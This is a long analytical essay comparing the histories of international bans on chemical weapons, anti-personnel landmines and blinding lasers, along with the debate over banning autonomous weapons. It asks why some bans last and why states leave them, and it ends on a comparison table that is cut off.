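Good drafting cannot explain why governments wanted the ban, or why most armies have kept to it. Price explains both through the history of the ban. He does not think gas is inherently worse than explosives, which also burn, crush and suffocate people. He argues that the 1899 declaration mattered even though it failed, because it had set gas apart from other weapons before any army depended on it. When Germany released chlorine in 1915, people could accuse it of breaking a rule, an accusation they could not make against an army that brought up more machine guns. Old ideas about poison as a treacherous weapon strengthened the accusation. Governments later treated not using gas as a mark of civilised conduct, and each war without it made its use seem more abnormal.

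A more sceptical explanation is that gas is not very useful. It drifts with the wind, can poison the ground an attacker wants to cross, and often achieves less than the same weight of high explosive. Masks and suits reduce its value further against a trained army, although they also slow the soldiers who wear them. Fear of retaliation could explain the rest of the restraint.

The sceptics have good evidence from the Second World War. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked the British chiefs of staff to study a gas attack on Germany, and called it absurd to bring morality into the question. The chiefs advised against an attack because they doubted gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts thought the Allies probably had them too.

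The choice of victims also fits the sceptics' view. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it against China, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. The people they attacked had few masks and little or no gas of their own. Price can reply that governments applied the taboo mainly among countries they regarded as civilised. That is plausible, though it makes the moral norm look less admirable.

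Deterrence does not fully explain the restraint. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against American forces with gas. American planners had considered using it against Japanese troops dug into caves and bunkers, where it might have worked well, but the United States kept to its policy of not using gas first. The taboo also limits the military value of chemical weapons, because generals who expect never to use a weapon spend little on training with it or improving it.

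These explanations lead to different forecasts. If armies refrain only because gas works badly, a much better chemical weapon would end their restraint, but if the taboo matters on its own, restraint should survive some improvement. These forecasts have been only partly tested. Nerve agents were far more lethal than earlier gases, and the superpowers still gave them up, but by then they had better protective suits and nuclear weapons. No chemical weapon has yet appeared that a well-equipped army badly needed and could not replace with something else.

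Giving up the stockpiles was nevertheless a real commitment. On 7 July 2023, workers at an army depot in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin. With that, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that its members had declared. The work ran far past its deadlines, and the total excludes any agents that governments had hidden.

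### What violators said

Iraq has used more gas than any other country since 1945. It later told UN inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard agent, 140 tonnes of tabun and more than 600 tonnes of sarin, mostly in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. UN investigators confirmed gas attacks on Iranians in 1984 and named Iraqi forces as the attackers in 1986. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people by the usual estimates. The international response was weak, but Iraq's attacks gave new urgency to the negotiations that produced the 1993 convention.

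UN inspectors found "clear and convincing evidence" that sarin rockets were used in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta on 21 August 2013, according to Al-Bab's *Quick guide to chemical weapons investigations in Syria*. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention that September and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Its forces then turned mainly to chlorine. The National's *UN war crimes team documents further Syrian regime use of banned chlorine* reported that a UN commission had documented 39 chemical attacks by 2018 and attributed 33 to the government.

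Two other bodies looked at fewer cases. By early 2023, an OPCW team had attributed five attacks to the Syrian government and a joint UN-OPCW inquiry had attributed another four, according to an American official quoted in Arms Control Today's *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use*. In January 2026, the OPCW (2026) added a tenth. Its team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people the team could name. The finding came more than nine years after the attack. By then Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen, and the new authorities gave the team full access to the country, which Assad's government had never done.

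The evidence on Sudan is less settled. The United States determined in April 2025 that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and it tightened its sanctions in July 2026 (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). A committee that Sudan set up found no evidence for the charge. In September 2026 the Washington Post described documents pointing to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Former OPCW officials who interviewed eight witnesses in 2026 found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals, but could not identify the substance or establish that anyone had used it as a weapon.

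In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), the United States asked Sudan to declare any chemical munitions and warned that Sudan could lose its seat on the OPCW's council. Sudan leaves the council in May 2027, but so does Rwanda, so this may only be rotation.

None of these governments claimed the right to use chemical weapons as it pleased. Syria's foreign ministry said in 2021 that Assad's government "categorically denies its use of poison gas", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Sudan told the convention's members in November 2026 that it was firmly committed to the treaty's principles, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026).

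Iraq came closest to an open defence. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used chemical weapons but said that Iran had used them first. Italy had likewise justified its gas attacks in Ethiopia as reprisals for atrocities. Both countries claimed an exception to the rule. The Geneva Protocol's reservations had encouraged such exceptions, but the 1993 convention does not allow them.

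Denying a chemical attack is easy, and denial did nothing for the people in Kafr Zeita. A government that denies an attack can also delay an investigation for years. But its denial leaves the rule intact for others to enforce, because no state has proposed a competing rule under which gas is lawful. In the terms used earlier, observance failed while legal force and membership held. The convention has 193 parties, and none has withdrawn. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

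### The exception for tear gas

Governments have been much more willing to claim a right to use tear gas. CS, the common tear gas, is a riot-control agent, a chemical whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends. The convention lets police use these agents, so police forces and armies can lawfully hold large stocks. It bars their use "as a method of warfare" but does not define that phrase.

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, the United States maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas. Its forces used thousands of tonnes of CS, a tear gas, in Vietnam, partly to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers. In 1969 the UN General Assembly rejected the US reading by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. President Ford gave up the first use of riot-control agents in war in 1975, except in defensive operations to save lives, such as rescuing a downed pilot. When the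 Senate approved the convention in 1997, it insisted on keeping that exception. The reasoning is close to Haldane's: a chemical should be allowed in some military operations because the alternative would kill more people.

The war in Ukraine has put the rule under heavy strain. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) confirmed riot-control grenades on the front line for a second time. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, tests found CS in all three alleged incidents that the second inquiry examined, but the inquiry did not identify who had used it.

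Ukraine's own investigation, which the OPCW assisted, found that the Russian military had used tear gas against Ukrainian troops. It focused on a grenade dropped into a trench in September 2024 and was the first inquiry to link the gas to Russian forces, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Ukraine counts about 14,000 such incidents since 2022, some 3,000 of which left troops needing medical care. The OPCW has confirmed only a handful of cases.

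According to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report in Dunya News, Western intelligence agencies found that Russian troops used gas to force Ukrainians out of their trenches and into the open, where the troops could shoot them. The gas itself may kill almost nobody, so a limit based on its own death rate would miss most of the harm.

In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called for the use of tear gas to stop and for the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia's envoy replied that Ukraine's 79-page report rested on a fabricated social media post (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia has also made accusations, including that Ukrainian forces twice used chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent, in early 2026 (Aleshin, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной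 конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). In this dispute, at least, Russia has not argued that tear gas is mild enough to be legal on a battlefield.

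## Why did the landmine ban refuse an exception for safer mines, and why are states leaving it?

Unlike gas, which was a new weapon when governments first banned it, anti-personnel landmines were ordinary equipment in almost every army by the 1990s. The complaint against them was largely technical, and engineers had a partial remedy in mines that switch themselves off. The 1997 Ottawa Convention banned all anti-personnel mines, including these. Five European members left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026.

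### A weapon that its victim sets off

An anti-personnel mine is set off by the person who steps on it, whereas most weapons are aimed and fired by a soldier. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), a study of how armies had used the weapon, these mines typically detonate under a load of about 5 to 50 kilograms, compared with 100 to 300 for anti-tank mines, so either a soldier or a small child can set one off. They also keep working after the war, for decades if they have waterproof plastic cases. The study cites a UN estimate that a mine was at least ten times more likely to hit a civilian after a war than a combatant during it.

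The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental groups, objected that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Campaigners were still using the line in November 2026, in an appeal against the new European mine production that Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) describes.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price argued that the campaign against landmines succeeded partly by "grafting", or attaching a new demand to rules governments already accepted. Campaigners tied mines to the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and to the stigma on poison gas. They also made governments explain in public why they needed mines, so campaigners no longer had to prove armies could do without them.

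The objection that mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child describes a fault that a mine able to recognise combatants would fix, but no such mine existed. The safer mines on offer destroyed themselves after a set time, which addressed the separate objection that mines stay dangerous after a war ends. Until its timer runs out, a self-destructing mine is no better than an older one at distinguishing soldiers from children.

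### Did armies need mines?

At an ICRC meeting in January 1994, national military experts all agreed that landmines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. The ICRC called for a total ban the following month. It then commissioned a study of the mines' military value because it could find no earlier one. Brigadier Patrick Blagden, who wrote the study, had served as a combat engineer in the British Army and had advised the UN on mine clearance.

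Blagden examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found that anti-personnel mines had not played a major part in deciding the outcome of any of them. At best, the mines had marginal tactical value in demanding conditions. An army that laid, marked and watched its minefields properly needed a lot of money and labour to do so, put its own troops at risk and restricted its own movements. Most armies did not do this properly, because they were careless, chose not to or could not follow the rules in the middle of a battle.

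Serving and retired officers from eight countries unanimously endorsed these conclusions in February 1996, two years after the earlier group had unanimously reached the opposite view. The choice of participants probably explains much of the difference. The 1996 officers spoke in a personal capacity and were invited by an organisation that already supported a ban. The study also relied on open sources and held mines to a hard standard, since few weapons decide a war by themselves and armies lay mines mainly to slow an attack. But it did present evidence, while defence ministries had mostly offered assertions.

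The study also concluded that the technical remedy, self-destructing and self-deactivating mines, was unlikely to reduce civilian casualties by much. It warned that remotely delivered mines, which the 1996 CCW protocol requires to have timers, could greatly increase the scale of mine warfare. The lower failure rate would then apply to many more mines.

### The American requests at Oslo

Governments first tried to limit mines through the CCW, where each had a veto. According to the ICRC study, delegations usually wanted rules that fit the mines they already owned or made. The talks produced the 1996 protocol, which set standards for self-destruction.

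In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. The final negotiations opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. Ninety states took part in full, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. China, Russia and India stayed out of the drafting.

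The United States joined late. President Clinton had called in 1994 for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, but his negotiators arrived in Oslo with conditions. The Institute for Policy Studies lists five:

- an exception for Korea
- a waiver for "mixed" systems, which combine anti-tank and anti-personnel mines
- an optional nine-year delay
- a clause allowing a country to opt out
- a right to sign with reservations.

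American forces relied on mines to help defend South Korea. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reports that American negotiators gave up the explicit Korean exception during the talks and pressed for the nine-year delay instead. The delay would have given the Pentagon time to develop alternatives. The treaty already allowed a ten-year phase-out, so the United States might have had up to 19 years to comply, according to the Spokesman-Review.

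The requested waiver for mixed systems would have exempted safer mines from the ban. Anti-tank mines stop vehicles, but enemy soldiers can walk up and remove them. American systems therefore scattered anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank mines to keep those soldiers away, and both kinds destroyed themselves after a set time. The Mail & Guardian described the request as one for an exemption for "smart" mines that protect anti-tank mines.

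The United States tried to obtain an exception through a definition. The draft allowed anti-vehicle mines to have anti-handling devices, which explode when somebody tampers with the mine. Such a device had to be part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The United States wanted to add "or near". Then an anti-personnel mine close to an anti-tank mine would have counted as an anti-handling device and been legal. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports that other delegates asked what "near" meant. One negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

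The request had some logic. The treaty allows other countries to fit an anti-tank mine with an anti-handling device, which can also kill a civilian. It forbids the American system, which did the same job with separate mines that would soon destroy themselves.

### Why the other governments refused

Supporters of a total ban did not trust self-destruct mechanisms to work in the field. The 1996 standard allowed for some failures, and even a mine with a perfect timer could not distinguish a soldier from a child while it was active. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had urged Washington to drop both the Korean exception and the one for self-destructing mines. Citing the US military's own archives, it argued that anti-personnel mines were not essential to defending Korea or protecting American soldiers.

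Some American officers agreed. James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had designed the strategy for protecting Seoul, called the mines "more or less a nuisance" that an attacker could easily remove, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Corners US on Land Mine Pact*.

Another reason to avoid exceptions was that they would have made the ban harder to verify. A senior diplomat told Velin that mines are easy to smuggle and hide and don't take a large factory to make. The treaty relies mainly on governments to report on themselves, with a fact-finding mission if enough members want one. If some models had stayed legal, investigators who found a hidden stock would also have had to determine which model it was and whether its timer worked.

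One exception would also have invited others. Venezuela wanted to keep the right to use mines in "exceptional situations" that seriously threatened its security and territory. Kuwait complained that the text ignored the security needs of some countries. Any state with a dangerous border could have asked for the same exception that the United States wanted for Korea. Delegates added that concessions to the United States would not bring in Russia or China, so the treaty would lose its clarity for the sake of one more member.

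Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the American demands. But African states made up about a third of the participants, and several of them, including Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. The African states stayed united behind an immediate ban without exceptions, which denied the United States a two-thirds majority. The United States withdrew from the conference on the last working day instead of forcing a vote it expected to lose. Axworthy said the treaty had "no exceptions and no loopholes", which was nearly true, although members may keep a minimum number of mines for training in detection and clearance.

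The United States and Britain also lost an argument about the preamble. They did not want it to suggest that anti-personnel mines are unable in principle to distinguish civilians from combatants. The 1996 protocol rested on the view that the trouble lay in bad mines or careless use, which better mines and better discipline could solve. The negotiators instead objected to the whole class of weapon, basing the ban in the final preamble partly on the principle that "a distinction must be made between civilians and combatants".

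The CCW protocol covers mines "primarily" designed to explode because of a person, and the drafters of the Ottawa treaty removed that word. The treaty forbids any mine designed to explode from a person's "presence, proximity or contact", and members promise never to use one "under any circumstances". A mine with a camera and software that recognised uniforms would still explode because of a person's presence, so the treaty would forbid it however accurate it was. The treaty allows a directional mine that a soldier fires by remote control, because the soldier decides when it explodes.

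### American policy after Oslo

On 17 September 1997 Clinton said he could not "in good conscience" sign the treaty (quoted in Kirkey). DVIDS reported that he ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives so that the United States could stop using self-destructing mines by 2003, and to have replacements ready in Korea by 2006. He later said the United States would join the treaty in 2006 if the alternatives were available. Like the later deadline for reliable cluster munitions, this plan depended on engineers delivering on time, and a new president abandoned it.

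In 2004 George W. Bush chose a limit based on the mine's design. American forces would give up long-lived mines everywhere, including Korea, after 2010, but could use self-destructing ones anywhere, with no end date. Barack Obama replaced this in 2014 with a limit based on geography, under which American forces would not use any anti-personnel mine outside the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump restored the distinction between long-lived and self-destructing mines in January 2020 and let commanders use self-destructing ones worldwide in exceptional circumstances. Joe Biden returned to Obama's limit in June 2022.

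Biden then made an exception of his own in November 2024, when he agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was forbidden to acquire them as a member of the convention. American officials stressed that the mines ran on batteries and would stop working within about two weeks at most. They also said Ukraine needed them because Russian infantry was now advancing on foot ahead of its vehicles. Mine survivors protested at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia that month. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden policy and its geographic limit.

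The United States had made no new anti-personnel mines since 1997, so its presidents reached opposite conclusions about much the same stock. Those who wanted to keep mines cited the self-destruct mechanism each time, but it had existed before the Oslo negotiations. The policy changed mainly because administrations disagreed about how much military risk they would run without mines.

US use of anti-personnel mines changed less than US policy on them. Between the 1991 Gulf War and the decision to supply Ukraine, US forces are known to have used the mines once, in Afghanistan in 2002. The stigma the treaty created may have contributed to that restraint, but so may the kinds of war the United States was fighting.

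### What the ban achieved

The convention took effect on 1 March 1999. Global Rift, citing the ICBL's annual report *Landmine Monitor 2026*, counts 94 countries that have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

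Casualties have gone the wrong way. The number of people recorded as killed or injured fell below 4,000 a year in the early 2010s, but later editions of the Monitor give much higher figures:

| Year | People killed or injured |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reported that the 2025 total includes 1,955 deaths and that at least 84% of the casualties were civilians. These figures cover unexploded shells, bombs and other remnants of war as well as mines, so they are a poor measure of the treaty's own effect.

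Most of the increase comes from countries outside the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria, neither of which is a member. Together they make up just over half of the world total. Many of the Syrian victims were civilians returning after the war to land full of old explosives. The European withdrawals cannot have raised the 2025 figure noticeably, because the first took effect four days before the end of the year.

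### Five withdrawals

A member can leave by notifying the UN and the other parties and explaining its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months later.

| Country | Notified the UN | Left the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The convention had 166 members in late 2025, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). By early December 2026, five countries had left and Lebanon had joined, leaving 162 members.

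The governments leaving the treaty cited Russia as their reason. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states declared that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" since they joined the treaty. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called neighbouring Russia an "aggressive, imperialist state" that was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly.

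The ministers' statement came closest to an argument from better technology when it mentioned the possible use of "new weapon systems and solutions". But it presented these as military options and did not say that modern mines spared civilians or that the objections of 1997 had lapsed. The ministers also promised to keep protecting civilians under humanitarian law, but that promise was about conduct rather than technology. Estonia said that it had no plans to develop, stockpile or use anti-personnel mines, which suggests that it was not leaving to get better ones. The ban's wording therefore held up against improvements in mines, and the five governments left because they feared an invasion.

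Fear of Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Governments that joined reluctantly may need less of a shock to leave. Finland and Poland had been hesitant members, and neither was bound until after 2011. Finland attended the Oslo conference only as an observer and asked for much longer than four years to destroy its stocks.

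The treaty's exit rule may also have led them to leave sooner. If a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. The rule stops a member from dropping the ban as soon as it is attacked, but it gives a member that expects an attack a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

All five countries remain parties to the 1996 CCW protocol, so they have gone from a ban on every anti-personnel mine to that protocol's rules on timers and fences. Euronews reports that Poland and Finland plan to manufacture millions of mines.

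### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine was already at war, so the exit rule blocked a quick withdrawal. It announced on 29 June 2025 that it was leaving, but in July it told the UN that it was suspending the convention while the war lasted. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) still described the step as a withdrawal that December. Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia, which has never joined, had used mines on a massive scale since 2022, creating "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

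The Monitor's editors, Canada and the UN all reject the suspension as unlawful. The convention contains no procedure for it, forbids reservations and applies "under any circumstances". General treaty law sometimes lets a state out of a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally, but normally only if the parties did not foresee the change. The drafters of this treaty foresaw war, since they wrote a rule about members who try to leave during one. They also refused Venezuela's request for an emergency exception and the United States' request for a right to withdraw if attacked.

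The ban still legally binds Ukraine, but it has not stopped Ukraine from using mines. UN News (2025) reported signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones appeared to have dropped, and the 2026 Monitor found that Ukraine had used them. The other members can object, but the treaty gives them no way to force a country under invasion to comply.

### The reply from the treaty's defenders

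Human Rights Watch (2025) called on governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning both the withdrawals and the attempted suspension, partly out of concern for countries far from Russia. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in 2025 that when one state weakens its commitment, the stigma fades and armed groups everywhere find it easier to use mines again. This is plausible but hard to test. *Landmine Monitor 2026* recorded new use by armed groups in a dozen countries, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, but such groups were laying mines long before 2025.

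Defenders of the ban also deny that mines would make the departing countries much safer, and they can cite the 1996 Red Cross study. But that study predates the war in Ukraine, where deep Russian minefields helped stop a counteroffensive in 2023. Supporters of withdrawal regard that as proof that mines work against a modern army. Those minefields, however, contained large numbers of anti-tank mines, which the Ottawa Convention has never prohibited. Finland and Poland could have laid anti-tank mines along their borders without leaving it. The military dispute is about how much anti-personnel mines add to anti-tank mines, which is close to what the United States and its critics argued about in Oslo.

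## Does the stated reason for a ban explain how long it lasts?

No country has left the ban on chemical weapons, but five have left the ban on anti-personnel mines. The reasons behind the two bans could explain the difference. Governments came to regard gas as a weapon no civilised army would use, but they objected to mines mainly because civilians can set them off as easily as soldiers. If that is the explanation, bans based on principle last longer because better technology cannot remove the reason for them. A simpler explanation is that Finland and Poland think mines would help them stop an invasion, while few governments think chemical weapons would.

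*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists 44 attempts to limit weapons since antiquity, with the motive and outcome of each. Twelve aimed only to prevent unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries worse than needed to put a soldier out of action. The outcome is unknown for two of these, and nine of the other ten largely or fully worked. Eight aimed only to reduce civilian casualties, and two of those were generally successful.

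This is only limited evidence that principled bans last longer, because the two groups differ in more than the stated reason. The reason could still matter, since an objection to needless suffering concerns what a weapon does when it works as intended, while civilian casualties often come from poor aim or duds, which engineers can reduce. But the weapons themselves are very different. The first group includes bayonets with saw teeth and bullets that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect, and the second includes aircraft and submarines. The form of the limits also differed. The two that succeeded in the second group were complete bans, on mines and cluster munitions, while most of the others tried to regulate how armies used a weapon they were keeping.

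### Rival explanations

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the outcomes depend on whether governments want a limit and whether they can make it work. Governments want one when a weapon's "perceived horribleness" outweighs its military value, and military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the states that have them keep them because they are uniquely effective. Gas offers a smaller advantage, and most armies have given it up.

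Whether a limit works depends partly on how clear it is. "No gas" is easy to understand in the middle of a war, but when a rule allows bombing some targets and forbids others, each side is tempted to stretch it. Militaries must also be able to comply. Treaties of the 1930s required a submarine to get a merchant crew to safety before sinking the ship, which was dangerous for the submarine, and compliance collapsed in the Second World War.

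Governments also need to be able to tell whether others are complying, though they don't always need inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no provision for verification, perhaps because a battleship is hard to build in secret. A limit is easier to keep if few states have to agree to it. The American-Soviet treaty restricting missile defences lasted through the Cold War, but the United States left in 2002 because of missiles in North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to it.

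According to Scharre and Lamberth, armies observe limits in wartime largely because they fear that the enemy will reply in kind, and legal status matters much less. The United States and the Soviet Union signed no agreement on neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing, yet they avoided an arms race in them.

Two older cases suggest that a principled reason may achieve little alone, and that a limit can last a long time without one. In 1139 a church council condemned the use of crossbows against Christians as "hateful to God", but crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the century. Japan's rulers never outlawed firearms, but from 1607 they concentrated the gunsmiths in one city and ordered very few guns, and the country largely did without guns for about 250 years. That restraint ended after American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan had no effective defence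 against them.

However, military value is not a completely separate explanation. Analysts usually judge it after armies have stopped developing a banned weapon, so the weapon may look less useful than it would have become. Campaigners can also change how horrible a weapon seems, so a moral argument may be one of the causes in Scharre and Lamberth's account rather than an alternative to it.

### The ban on blinding lasers

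The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best modern example of a ban based on principle. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and a strong enough beam could also destroy a person's sight. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalled in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few interested states opposed the idea and most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

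Opponents of a ban on blinding lasers argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The ICRC devoted one of its four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to comparing blindness with other war injuries. It based its case for a ban on unnecessary suffering. A laser can destroy part of the retina, no treatment can repair the damage, and sudden blindness can cause severe depression. Campaigners could not call the weapon indiscriminate, because a soldier could aim it precisely. Doswald-Beck found that many officials readily accepted a duty to protect civilians but struggled with the idea of limiting what an army could do to enemy soldiers.

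In 1993 France requested a review conference of the CCW to deal with landmines, and Sweden pressed for the conference to consider new protocols as well. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on blinding lasers. Only the United States opposed it outright. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

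Two products soon made the threat seem less remote. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was designed to jam optical equipment but could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Defense Department in July. On 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently and backed the negotiations.

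The conference adopted the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* on 13 October 1995, with a definition based largely on Perry's announcement. The protocol forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It also forbids transferring them to anyone.

The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a laser rangefinder could face war crimes charges. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons therefore permits lasers for finding ranges, marking targets and attacking optical equipment. It excludes accidental blinding from the ban but requires governments to take feasible precautions against it. Ten states wanted to ban production too. Four objected that this would require verification,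 which the conference had no time to negotiate, so the protocol includes neither a production ban nor verification.

The ban also permits lasers designed only to dazzle people for a few moments. It defines a serious disability as eyesight worse than 20/200, meaning the victim cannot see at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. Engineers can therefore make a laser lawful by making it less harmful, which they cannot do with an anti-personnel mine. In practice, whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance. Doswald-Beck pointed out that a laser that blinds temporarily at one range will blind permanently at a shorter one.

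The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser during the conference, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its product. Twenty years later, the law professor Crootof (2015) wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no party had violated the protocol and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* gives moral objections much of the credit for the ban on blinding lasers, but also describes a more self-interested motive. The ICRC had warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Rich armies could expect to lose their lead in the technology within a few decades, and then their own soldiers would be targets. Crootof argues that the ban held because militaries gave up so little by accepting it. Dazzlers, which American forces used in Iraq, could often serve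 the same military purpose.

The record fits either account. Blinding lasers had military backers, since the US Army had been about to buy one, but the backers were few and the protocol let them keep almost every other laser. No army is known to have needed blinding lasers enough since then to seriously test the ban.

### Why autonomous weapons fit the earlier campaigns badly

Human Rights Watch offered the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, doubted that it would work. They compared how the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons described each problem, whom they recruited and where they negotiated. The campaign against autonomous weapons recruited allies and informed governments much as the earlier two had, but its message and choice of institution suited its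 issue less well.

The earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines had simple messages: blinding is cruel, and mines maim civilians. Each weapon caused a recognisable injury, and the landmine campaign had photographs of victims. An autonomous weapon causes no characteristic wound, because it can carry the same bullets or explosives as other weapons. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the problem sound futuristic, and the same impression had delayed action on lasers.

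Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, whereas mines and blinding lasers are kinds of objects. The same system may select its own targets at one time and wait for an operator at another, so it is hard to say which weapons a ban would cover. Autonomous weapons also do not necessarily break the rules that the campaigns against mines and blinding lasers relied on. They need not cause unnecessary suffering, and better technology might enable them to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They do violate the principle of meaningful human control, but that was not yet a binding rule of humanitarian law.

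When the landmine campaigners left the CCW, Canada was leading them and support for a ban was already growing. In 2020 only 30 CCW members supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and no government was leading the effort as Canada had. Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to leave and suggested challenging the custom of deciding by consensus, which the convention does not strictly require. They also recommended emphasising human dignity, as they had in 2019, and replacing the proposed ban with a duty to keep weapons under human control.

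That duty would avoid the need to define a forbidden class of weapons, but it regulates how armies use weapons they keep, and Scharre and Lamberth found that such rules tend to fail in war. Because autonomy is invisible from outside, neither side could be confident that the other was matching its restraint. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments could restrict something visible instead. For example, governments that feared swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones. Inspectors could check that more easily, but armies would have to give up remotely piloted ones too.

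Crootof is more pessimistic about a ban. She lists twelve conditions that help a ban succeed, drawn from her own research and that of another legal scholar, Sean Watts. They include that the weapon is ineffective, the prohibition is clear and others can identify violations. She thinks only the strength of the public campaign clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch replies that the weapons' revolutionary potential makes a ban more urgent. That may be right, but the same potential also gives armies a reason to refuse a ban.

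Rosert and Sauer compared two campaigns that succeeded and one that had not finished, so they could not check whether failed campaigns had used the same methods. They acknowledge that they cannot rank the components of a good strategy or say which combinations are enough. They also studied how campaigners obtain a ban, but an argument that persuades governments to sign a treaty in peacetime may do little to keep them in it when they fear an invasion.

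### Comparing the cases

| Limit | Ground | Form | Main pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows, 1139 | Principled | Ban on use against Christians | Military usefulness | Armies ignored it |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Technical | Five-year ban | Better aircraft | Several major powers did not renew it |
| Gas, from 1899 | Mainly principled | Ban, defined by purpose since 1993 | New chemicals and wars | Many violations, but no withdrawals from the 1993 convention |
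| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930s | Principled | Rules on use | World war | Compliance collapsed |
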